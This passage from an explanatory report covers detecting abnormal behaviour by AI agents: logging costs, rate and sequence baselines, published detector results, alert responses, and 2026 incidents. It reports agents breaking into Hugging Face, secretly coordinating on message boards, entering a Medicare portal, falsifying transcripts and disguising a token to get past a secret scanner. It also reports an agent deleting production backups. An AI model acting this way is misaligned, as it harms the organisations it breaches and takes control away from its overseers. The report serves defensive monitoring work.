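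Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The report doesn't explain how the CSA chose the 228 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Another 18% said their organisations used no agents. If the CSA counted them in this question and none answered "very clearly", the share giving that answer among organisations with agents would be 39% instead of 32%, which is still a minority.

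In another result, which seems to contradict the headline, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, but only 25% agreed strongly. That is close to the 32% who could distinguish agents very clearly. Many organisations can probably reconstruct who did what with some effort, but only about a quarter to a third are confident that they can. An earlier CSA survey had similar results. Strata, the identity company that commissioned it, reported that 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 84% of respondents to the same survey doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access.

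Baron also gives a likely reason for the difficulty. Agents work under a person's identity in 31% of organisations and use shared service accounts in 43%. Only 36% give agents their own identities. Respondents could choose several answers, so one organisation may do all three.

### What the records cost

Good records contain sensitive data. The kettle record contains little sensitive data beyond a customer number, but the ticket's text would add a name and an address, and an error message might add the order key. OpenTelemetry's conventions therefore leave out the model's instructions and messages by default. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers redaction in the collector, a program that receives the records and forwards them to storage. If the shop runs its own collector, the company that stores its logs doesn't receive the redacted text.

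But removing the text also removes evidence. The shop would still have a record of thirty refunds, but not of the line in the ticket that caused them. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every call, like the one in the table, and store the full text separately for a shorter time, where only a few people can read it.

The full text also takes up far more space than short records, because a model receives its whole context again at every step. If each step adds 4 kilobytes and a coding agent takes 100 steps, storing the full input each time takes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 20,200 kilobytes, or about 20 megabytes for one run. Storing only the new text takes 400 kilobytes. With 2,000 tickets a day, ten spans per ticket and one kilobyte per span, the support agent's short records would take up about 7 gigabytes a year.

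Many teams save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. Snowflake, which sells storage for such data, warns that sampling leaves gaps when teams need the data most. If the shop keeps a random 10% of traces and all thirty fraudulent refunds happen in one run, it has a 90% chance of losing that run's trace. If the refunds are spread over thirty runs, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of keeping at least one of the traces, but on average it would keep only three of the thirty.

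It is safer to decide whether to keep a run's records after the run ends, when the shop knows what the agent did, and to keep the records of every run that included a refund. A rule that keeps only runs with errors would discard the records of this attack, because all thirty refunds succeeded.

How long a company needs to keep the records depends on how late it might discover a problem. The scanner found the order key 17 days after it leaked, so if the shop deleted its logs after 14 days, it would have lost those from the first three days of the leak. Some leaked keys stay public for years, so it seems sensible to keep the short records for at least a year, subject to the legal limits on storing personal data.

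The records also contain information about employees. A trace of Lena's assistant shows when she worked, what she asked for and how often she had to correct it. Snowflake advertises that its gateway can add up requests by user and team. This helps a company divide costs, but a manager could use the same figures to rank staff. The shop can replace names with codes and let only investigators look up whom a code stands for. It should also tell employees what it records. People who suspect their manager reads every prompt may switch to a personal AI account, which the shop's logs would not cover in any detail.

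## How are abnormal API calls detected, and how reliable is detection?

If the shop's support agent handles 2,000 tickets a day with about 12 API calls each, it makes 24,000 calls a day. That is too many for people to read, so a program has to pick out the suspicious ones. A program that counts calls will find thirty refunds on one ticket, but it will miss an individual refund that the customer had no right to, because the record of that refund looks like any other. Several researchers have built detectors that find around nine in ten abnormal runs, though mostly among runs created for testing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's detector missed 17% of the harmful actions in a test on real ones.

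### Rules and counts

A fixed rule forbids something outright. For example, the shop could forbid the support agent from exporting customer data and block every call it makes to the order system's export function. The rule works from the first day because it needs no records of past behaviour, and an employee who sees the alert knows at once what happened. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. If the agent reads 5,000 customer records one at a time, it collects the same data without calling the export function.

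A rate baseline would catch this. The shop counts the agent's calls per session for a few weeks, then calculates the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far the counts usually lie from the mean. It then gives each new session a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the number of calls in the new session, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 3, a session with 30 calls has a z-score of (30 − 12) / 3 = 6.

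If the counts followed a bell curve, a score of 6 or higher would occur about once in a billion sessions. Real counts include more extreme values, because a customer who returns many items can easily need 30 calls. For a distribution of unknown shape, the share of sessions that score z or higher could be as large as 1 / (1 + z²). For a score of 6, that is 1 in 37, or 54 sessions a day. The shop should therefore set its threshold from its own records. If its staff can check five alerts a day, it can look up the score that only five sessions a day exceeded in those records.

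The total number of calls can also stay normal when the mix of calls changes. A session with one order lookup, ten refunds and one reply has 12 calls and a z-score of 0. The shop needs separate counts for refunds, record reads and any other action that could do harm.

In 1987, Dorothy Denning proposed a general model of intrusion detection that many later systems followed. A system built on this model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares new records with the profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile when necessary.

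### The order of calls

An intruder who takes over a program may make only calls that the program normally makes, but in an unusual order. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) therefore recorded programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system, and defined normal behaviour by which calls tend to occur close together. In their first experiments, this pattern stayed stable while standard Unix programs ran normally. Departures from it revealed several common intrusions through sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which prints files.

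The shop can do the same with its agent's API calls. Suppose that after 1,000 past refunds, the agent's next call was a reply 900 times and another refund once. A reply then has a probability p of 0.9, and another refund has a probability of 0.001. The surprise of a call, in bits, is

surprise = −log₂ p

so the reply scores 0.15 bits and the second refund about 10. If the agent issues thirty refunds in a row, 29 of them follow another refund, and together they score about 290 bits.

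If one call had never followed another in the records, its probability would be 0 and its surprise infinite, so sequence models reserve a small probability for new pairs. When the shop combines the scores for a session, a sum makes every long session look suspicious, and an average can hide one odd call among forty ordinary ones, so checking the highest single score also helps.

This method suits a mail program, whose code is the same every day, better than it suits an agent. If a customer mistypes an order number, the agent may look up three orders, ask a question and start again. That sequence is rare but correct. In later work, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour from both prepared test cases and live use. The shop could likewise run its agent on invented tickets with rare but legitimate requests, so that the baseline includes these sequences before real customers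 need them.

### Models that learn from whole runs

A learned model can process a whole run at once, including each call's input and output text. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines this text with the order of calls. Its software works out which tools come before which in an agent's normal runs and splits those runs into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit. For an agent that refers patients to hospital departments, one condition might be that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The software flags a new run if its calls come in an unfamiliar order, or if the order is familiar but the conditions don't fit, as when back pain leads to psychiatry.

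In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal runs. The network checks whether a run's steps suit the task and whether it can reconstruct their sequence, and flags runs that fail as abnormal. Advani first tried averaging all the steps of a run into one set of numbers, but the best detector of that kind reached an F1 score of only 0.69 because averaging hides a single bad step among many good ones.

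*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a run as a graph in which each agent or tool is a point and each message or call is a line between two points, with its content attached. When several agents share a task, an investigator can use the graph to trace harmful text, for example from an incoming email through two agents to an outgoing one. The system detected the attacks that the researchers staged on an email assistant and on Microsoft's Magentic-One, but two case studies can't establish how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

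The detector in *AegisMCP* (2025) scores a graph of MCP activity in ten-second windows, using the types of call, their destinations and the amounts of data. It never reads the content, so the shop wouldn't have to expose its customers' messages to another system.

However, leaving out the content may reduce accuracy too much. Zavrak (2026) measured the difference in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a short code for the arguments reached 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, the same type of detector reached 0.89. On this data, the text mattered far more than the graph of links between calls. A set of decision trees that ignored those links scored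 highest, at 0.975, compared with 0.917 for the best graph model.

Even the 0.975 may be too high, because some of the detector's success could come from recognising how one language model writes. The attacks all targeted GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions came from eight models, including GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak's main results avoid a similar problem by using different tasks in the training and test data. When the same tasks appeared in both, he found that the score of the detector without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because it could recognise the tasks.

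The shop could also give the trace to a second language model and ask whether the agent's actions fit the task. This needs no training on the shop's own records, and the second model can write an explanation for the analyst. However, it is much slower than using decision trees. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares about 4,000 milliseconds for a language model with 1.19 milliseconds for decision trees.

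That paper is about false success, in which an agent reports that it finished a task when it didn't. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the decision trees found 72% of the false successes and the best language-model judge found 13%. The judges tended to rate a run as more complete if the agent had described it confidently. Half of the runs the decision trees flagged were false alarms.

### What the published tests measured

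The table gives results for the detectors with the clearest figures. The recall and false-positive rates aren't strictly comparable, because each test had its own definition of "abnormal".

| Test | Source of the abnormal behaviour | Recall | False-positive rate | When the result comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two strongest models | Deliberately disturbed runs of a clinic agent and a purchasing agent | 93–97% | About 3–8% | After the run |
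| Advani | Wrong steps that GPT-5 inserted into normal runs | 86–93% | About 4–10% | 0.03 seconds per run on a graphics processor |
| StepShield, language-model judge | Coding runs that language models wrote | 95% | 5.6% | During the run |
| StepShield, 847 fixed patterns | The same coding runs | 86% | 78% | During the run, often before anything goes wrong |
| Anthropic | 52 actions from employees' real sessions | 83% | 0.4% of calls | Before the action |

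Liu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, so the range in the table is calculated from their precision, recall and accuracy. Those figures are consistent with each other only if they tested about 300 normal runs per agent and flagged between 10 and 23 of them. Advani's range is calculated the same way from his precision and recall.

At 2,000 sessions a day, a rate of 3–8% would give the shop 60 to 160 false alerts daily. Anthropic's 0.4% rate is per call rather than per session, so at 24,000 calls a day it would produce 96 false alerts, which is within the same range. Real attacks would be rare among the alerts, for the same reason as with secret scanners.

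Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built *StepShield*, a benchmark that also measures whether an alert comes in time. They collected 127 incident patterns, some from agents they had monitored themselves, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write coding runs based on them. They paired each harmful run with a harmless run on the same task. Reviewers marked the step where each harmful run goes wrong, and an alert counts as early if it comes at that step or within the next three.

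Only 23% of detections by the fixed patterns were early, about the same share as for alerts raised at random moments. More than three-quarters of their alerts came while the agent was still doing legitimate work. These count as catches in ordinary recall, so the 86% recall in the table is mostly luck. Detectors that judge what a step means did about four times as well on timing. The judge's false-positive rate of 5.6% is also encouraging, but it comes from only 108 harmless runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%.

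Fixed rules may still be useful for the shop despite these results, because reading a refund amount from a labelled field is much easier than using patterns to search program code for suspicious text.

Advani's network had an F1 score of 0.96 on runs of two to five steps but 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, which matters here because the support agent averages 12 calls. He also tested it on 3,802 manipulated runs from a security benchmark and 184 failures of multi-agent systems, and it detected 86% and 92% of them, respectively. Neither set contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

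Training data can also cause false positives. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model on 80,851 examples from cybersecurity sources and 35,026 synthetic traces. Because the examples focused on attacks, the model flagged much harmless activity, and changing the prompt didn't fix the problem. Zavrak reports that the model's false-positive rate on harmless data was 66.7%.

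Of these tests, only Anthropic's used both real traffic and real harmful actions. Liu and colleagues came close by testing a vulnerability-detection agent that a technology company used in production. The detector found 132 of 140 abnormal sequences, but testers had injected these in a sandbox, and the published result includes no false-positive rate. Felicia and colleagues explain that researchers rely on invented runs because companies won't release their logs and real incidents are too rare for statistical analysis. Real incidents also have no matching harmless runs for comparison.

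### When every count looks normal

Suppose the agent refunds the broken kettle for a typical amount, using 12 calls in the usual sequence, but the order belongs to someone else, or the customer bought the kettle two years ago. The counts and sequence match those of a proper refund, so the shop can find the mistake only by comparing the refund with the reason for it.

Liu and colleagues gave their purchasing agent requests that led it to the wrong department through a familiar sequence of calls. One language model, GPT-OSS-120B, detected 13 of 150 such runs when it judged the traces unaided, and 130 when it was given conditions that software had learned from normal runs. In the email assistant studied by He and colleagues, an attack could also take exactly the same path through the system as a normal automatic reply, differing only in the content of the messages.

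A missing step is also hard to notice. If the agent refunds the kettle without checking the purchase date, the run is one lookup shorter but otherwise looks normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission barely changes a run's structure, so its detector compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs.

The shop can turn much of the purpose into rules. Before each refund, a program can check that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, that the purchase was recent enough and that the agent looked up the order earlier in the same trace. These checks use the shop's own data and take milliseconds. The shop still needs a language model or a person to judge whether the kettle was broken and whether the customer asked for a refund or a new lid.

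Anthropic's detector for Claude Code checks whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action is related to the user's goal. In one case, a user told the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A single delete call would not stand out in call counts, but the job could have been someone else's.

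The detector lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without a check. For most other actions, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then gives a quick yes or no. This first stage errs towards blocking. It wrongly flags 8.5% of calls and misses 6.6% of real harmful actions. If it flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully, which cuts false positives to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

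The detector doesn't receive what the agent wrote about its own actions, so the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve them. The detector performed worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and the tool results. This result fits the finding that confident language misleads judges.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly allow the agent to overwrite the project's history. The detector missed nine of the 52 actions tested (17%), but with so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

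Detection may be much less reliable when requests are ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which 81% of dangerous actions went through and 19.8% of harmless ones were blocked. This account is second-hand, and another Claude model did most of the labelling.

The shop can't simply copy Anthropic's design, because the person who states the task in a support ticket may be the attacker. In Claude Code, the user's messages come from a developer whom the company trusts, so they are a good guide to what the agent should do. If the shop's detector relied on tickets in the same way, a customer could authorise thirty refunds by writing that shop policy now allows them. The detector has to compare each refund with the shop's policy and order records, and treat the ticket as a claim to check.

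### Baselines that go out of date

All methods that learn from past behaviour depend on future behaviour being similar. The support agent's normal work includes lost parcels, broken kettles and complaints in Finnish, and the mix changes before Christmas. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) argues that false positives in production mostly come from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as backups that read large amounts of data or engineers who use emergency access during an outage. Similarly, if the kettle's manufacturer announced a recall, the support agent would correctly issue hundreds of refunds in an afternoon, which a detector might flag as abnormal.

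The agent also changes. Suppose the shop moves to a new language model that needs only 8 calls for a typical ticket, with the same standard deviation of 3. Under the old baseline, a session still reaches a z-score of 3 at 21 calls, although an updated baseline would put that threshold at 17. The old baseline raises no extra alarms, so the shop may not notice that detection has become less sensitive.

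The company that runs an MCP server can alter a tool's definition after a user has approved it, and *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that the program on the agent's side has no built-in way to detect this. The shop could detect the change by storing a fingerprint of each definition when it approves the tool and checking later versions against it.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises collecting two to four weeks of data for a first baseline, including how often the agent uses each tool and how often it hands a case to a person. AWS then suggests updating the baseline using a rolling window of a week for an agent under active development, and of a month or longer for a stable one. It warns that a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. AWS sells a monitoring service that calculates such baselines, but the advice makes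 sense with any tool.

This advice is harder to follow if the shop changes its agent every two weeks, because each baseline would barely be ready before the next version made it outdated. The shop could run a few thousand old tickets through each new version in a test environment and use the resulting call counts as the initial baseline. It could also lower the refund limit and rely more on fixed rules for the first days after a release.

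An alert based on a rolling baseline can miss misuse that grows slowly. Suppose a shop's agent issues 100 refunds a day with a standard deviation of 10, and the shop sets an alert at a z-score of 3. Each week it recalculates the mean from the week before. Some customers discover a phrase that gets them refunds they aren't entitled to and share it, so the daily number of refunds rises by 20 each week. In the first week, 120 refunds a day give a z-score of 2, below the threshold. The mean then moves to 120, so 140 refunds a day in the second week also give a z-score of 2. By the tenth week, the agent issues 300 refunds a day, 200 of them unjustified, and the shop has had no alert. At 45 euros per refund, the unjustified refunds cost the shop 9,000 euros a day.

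The original baseline would have raised an alert in the second week, when 140 refunds scored 4. AWS recommends baselines partly because they reveal gradual changes that fixed limits miss, but a short rolling window makes those changes part of the baseline. AWS tells teams to stay sensitive to real anomalies while they update the baseline, without explaining how.

The shop can keep both baselines, using the rolling one for daily alerts and the original one for a monthly check in which a person looks into why the numbers have changed. It should also exclude sessions with unresolved alerts when it recalculates the mean. Attackers adapt to any limits they discover, so it helps to use a figure the agent doesn't influence, such as the number of returned parcels the warehouse receives. If refunds have tripled and that number hasn't risen, something is wrong.

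### What to do about an alert

A detector's false alarms matter more or less depending on what happens after each one. The shop can choose among five responses.

| Response | Effect on a real attack | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | None at the time, but it helps a later investigation | A little storage |
| Alert an analyst | Stops whatever is left once someone reads the alert | About five minutes of work, and less attention for the next alert |
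| Slow the agent down | Limits the damage until someone can act | The customer waits for seconds or minutes |
| Ask a person first | Stops the action if the person recognises the problem | The customer waits for an answer, and staff get used to approving |
| Suspend the credential | Stops every later call with it | All work that needs the credential stops |

AWS also recommends sending alerts about performance problems to automated investigation, those about odd behaviour to human review, and those about possible security problems to someone who can act immediately. It warns that teams that treat every anomaly as equally urgent start to ignore real problems.

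Slowing down a program that behaves unusually is an old idea that deserves more use. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built a Linux extension that detects unusual sequences of system calls and delays the program that makes them. The shop could delay the second refund on a ticket by one second, the third by two, the fourth by four and so on. A customer with three broken items would wait three seconds in total, which she wouldn't notice. The prompt injection that issued thirty refunds in four minutes would manage only twelve in the first hour. But a delay doesn't prevent a single harmful call, and neither does a detector that stops a run one step late. The detector in *TrajAD* (2026) checks each step and halts the run before the next, so if step 7 were a bad refund, it would prevent step 8 but the refund would still go out.

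Anthropic's data suggest that consent fatigue is severe when people are asked to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research firm replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic detector blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

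Anthropic was arguing for its own feature. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful. Still, in sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automatic detector (2.4%), although the users who chose each mode may have done different kinds of work. According to the same page, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people seem to pay attention when questions are rarer and more substantial. The shop would probably get better decisions by asking an employee about five unusual refunds a day, with the ticket and order side by side, than by asking about every refund over 20 euros.

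When Anthropic's detector blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. After a false alarm, therefore, the agent usually only has to retry once. If every false alarm ended the session instead, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would stop about 55% of sessions with 200 checked calls (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰).

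Suspending the key is the most damaging response to a false alert, because it causes the same outages as revoking a leaked key. Pausing the run that caused the alert and leaving the key active is usually enough. The shop should suspend the key if several runs misbehave at once, or if someone uses it from outside the shop's systems, because pausing the agent wouldn't stop a thief who has a copy.

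## How long has it taken to notice agents acting outside their task?

In the 2026 cases where the dates of both the act and its discovery are known, it took between two days and eight weeks for anyone to notice that an AI agent had gone outside its task. Nearly all of these agents belonged to AI developers, which were training or testing them with some safeguards switched off. Companies that run agents in production have published much less about how long they take to notice.

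| Case (all 2026) | Setting | Act | Noticed | Made public | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, noticed by the target | Test | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 16 July | At most 2½ days |
| The same break-in, noticed by OpenAI, which ran the agents | Test | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days |
| Agents' message board inside OpenAI | Training and test | From 12 May | First around 26 May, by OpenAI | August | About 2 weeks |
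| Australian Medicare portal | Test | 18 June | 11 or 12 August, by OpenAI | 24 September | 54 or 55 days |
| Anthropic's models in three outside organisations | Test | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | At most 4 months |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use | No date given | No date given | 20 July | Unknown |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat instead. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and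 files on a message board that OpenAI never intended to exist, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first leak from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access about two days later, on Monday 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the break-in through its own monitoring. A language model sorts its security telemetry (the records that its servers and networks produce), and several signals together revealed the break-in. The disclosure doesn't give the hour of detection.

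When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents these were. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related API calls in its own research systems. At that point nothing connected the calls with Hugging Face.

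The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Both companies had also found the same outside account. The companies learned who was responsible only by comparing these records. OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack ended and was for different misbehaviour. This fits iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, in which unnamed sources say OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

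### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

- Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, the monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many possible entry points on other machines. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
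- On 5 July, an alert followed the failure of an internal server that supplied software packages to the agents. Responders found an administrator account that the agents had created, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better detection would have added little on 27 June, because the responders already had a real alert and the right explanation for it two weeks before the break-in. They had no rule requiring them to stop the test. OpenAI adds that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

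Detection failed on the morning of 13 July, when agents used a forged administrator credential to query eight administrator-only functions of the package server. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert for that day, and its report doesn't explain why the tool didn't react to identity-related calls until 19 July.

The response was also slow. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Before that, at 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets manager, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

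### What would have shortened the delay

Monitoring on the agents' side could probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI now has a language model read the agents' reasoning and tool calls, and claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, and no one has independently confirmed its claim. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

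They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications, where an agent had made it look as if it ran a different command. This is a reason to be careful with such records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a separate log.

Secret scanning might have helped Hugging Face, the target, more than faster alerts. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the company's site. A scan that checked whether tokens still worked could have found them first, and Hugging Face could then have revoked them. The agents might still have got in another way, since other agents had found six exposed tokens in May.

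Narrower permissions would have had a limited effect. The agents could create the first message board because they shared a credential that could write files to the package server, although they only needed to fetch packages. A read-only credential would have prevented that board, and a separate credential for each agent would have made it easier to trace who wrote what. But OpenAI removed the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, and the agents had a new board by 8 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the new board required only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

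### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the longest delay among those with known dates. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent in an internal test was researching public medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

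OpenAI discovered this almost eight weeks later, in a review of stored records from "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date of discovery, while Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The records had existed since June, but nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI was reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face break-in.

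OpenAI then took about another month to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed this to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its email arrived on 10 September in a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency checks this inbox once a day, and staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. They informed the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

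Roughly 30 of the 84 days between the access and the email had nothing to do with detection. Monitoring the agent's calls could have removed most of the other 54. If an agent fails to get restricted data from one site and then runs its own instructions on another site's server, a simple rule or a second model could flag it the same day.

Services Australia didn't notice the access until it read OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry will also examine why its own systems didn't detect it. The portal exists to publish statistics, so a new file created through its public reporting page should be rare. If the server logged such changes, an alert on them would probably have revealed the access in June.

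A privilege review of the agent's credentials wouldn't have helped, because the agent used no account or password. OpenAI could have limited which sites the agent could reach, but an agent that researches public spending needs much of the web. It would be more useful to review the server's permissions. If the reporting program had been allowed to read only the published tables and write nothing, the agent would have found much less, although nobody would have noticed it any sooner.

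### Tests, internal use and production

Anthropic's cases are harder to assess. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the company's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, so the first act was detected within four months at most. Since the configuration was at fault, checking what each test can reach before it begins seems the most promising remedy.

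OpenAI had more success noticing this when its own staff used an agent under supervision. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a long-running internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack but also published them on GitHub. OpenAI says it closed the post "quickly" but doesn't give a time. Other people had already copied the method into their own work, so even a short delay was too long to keep the result private. Blocking the agent from posting outside the company would have been more useful than an alert, if the block had held. OpenAI did restrict external access, but the model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions.

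In another case, a secret scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, so the model disguised the token and the scanner no longer recognised it. The model said that it was avoiding the scanner, both to the user and in its reasoning, so a monitor that read those explanations would have had plain evidence.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's design for Claude Code, which withholds the agent's explanations from the detector because they can mislead it. The two approaches are compatible if a company uses the explanations only as reasons to stop an agent, not as reasons to let it continue. For example, the company would stop an agent that says it is avoiding a scanner, but would not let one continue just because it says the user would approve.

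In the clearest production case, PocketOS disclosed that a coding agent had deleted its production database and all volume-level backups with a single API call in nine seconds, according to the *IAM & Security Weekly Briefing*. The newsletter doesn't report when anyone noticed, but a person couldn't have responded to an alert in time to stop the deletion. The company should have denied the agent permission to delete the backups or kept a copy the agent couldn't reach.

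### Changes to monitoring

OpenAI made the most detailed changes. Before July, it monitored reasoning mainly when its employees used coding agents. It is now extending this to training and tests, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

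The last rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June because it makes stopping the default. It would also have helped on 19 July. If staff had learned of the 12:03 alert within 30 minutes and paused the tests 30 minutes later, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, well before they read the 956 secrets. But these times are goals, and OpenAI's report doesn't record how often staff meet them or how many false alerts they handle.

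OpenAI is also introducing a common baseline for monitoring accounts and networks, more sensors on individual machines, decoys, and a tool for stopping all tests of a given kind at once. In an interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems, but he gave no figure.

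OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model and built a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, then restored limited access. Over the next several weeks, until it published its account on 20 July, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention.

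The test is weak evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour but doesn't give the catch rate, the number of tasks or the false-alarm rate. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low in severity, but a company with a similar agent in production might well rate two of those cases as serious. In one, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without good reason. In the other, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, which did no harm only because it timed out.

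The break-in at Hugging Face happened mostly over a weekend, so some early signals may have gone unanswered until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

### Cases that nobody has found

All of these delays come from incidents that someone discovered and disclosed, so they can't show how long detection usually takes. The slowest cases are missing because nobody has found them yet. Suppose half of all incidents come to light after a week and the other half after a year. Someone who looked up September's incidents in December would find only the first half and conclude that detection takes a week.

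Some of the fastest cases are missing too. If a monitor paused the online shop's support agent after the second bad refund, the shop would have little reason to publish anything.

Disclosure also depends on factors largely unrelated to how common such behaviour is. Without the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI might never have searched its old records, and the Medicare case might still be unknown. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about another group of agents that had taken over a German wiki as a message board. ITPro mentions six further cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI revealed in September. OpenAI therefore accounts for most of the known cases, but it has also searched its records more thoroughly than most companies could.

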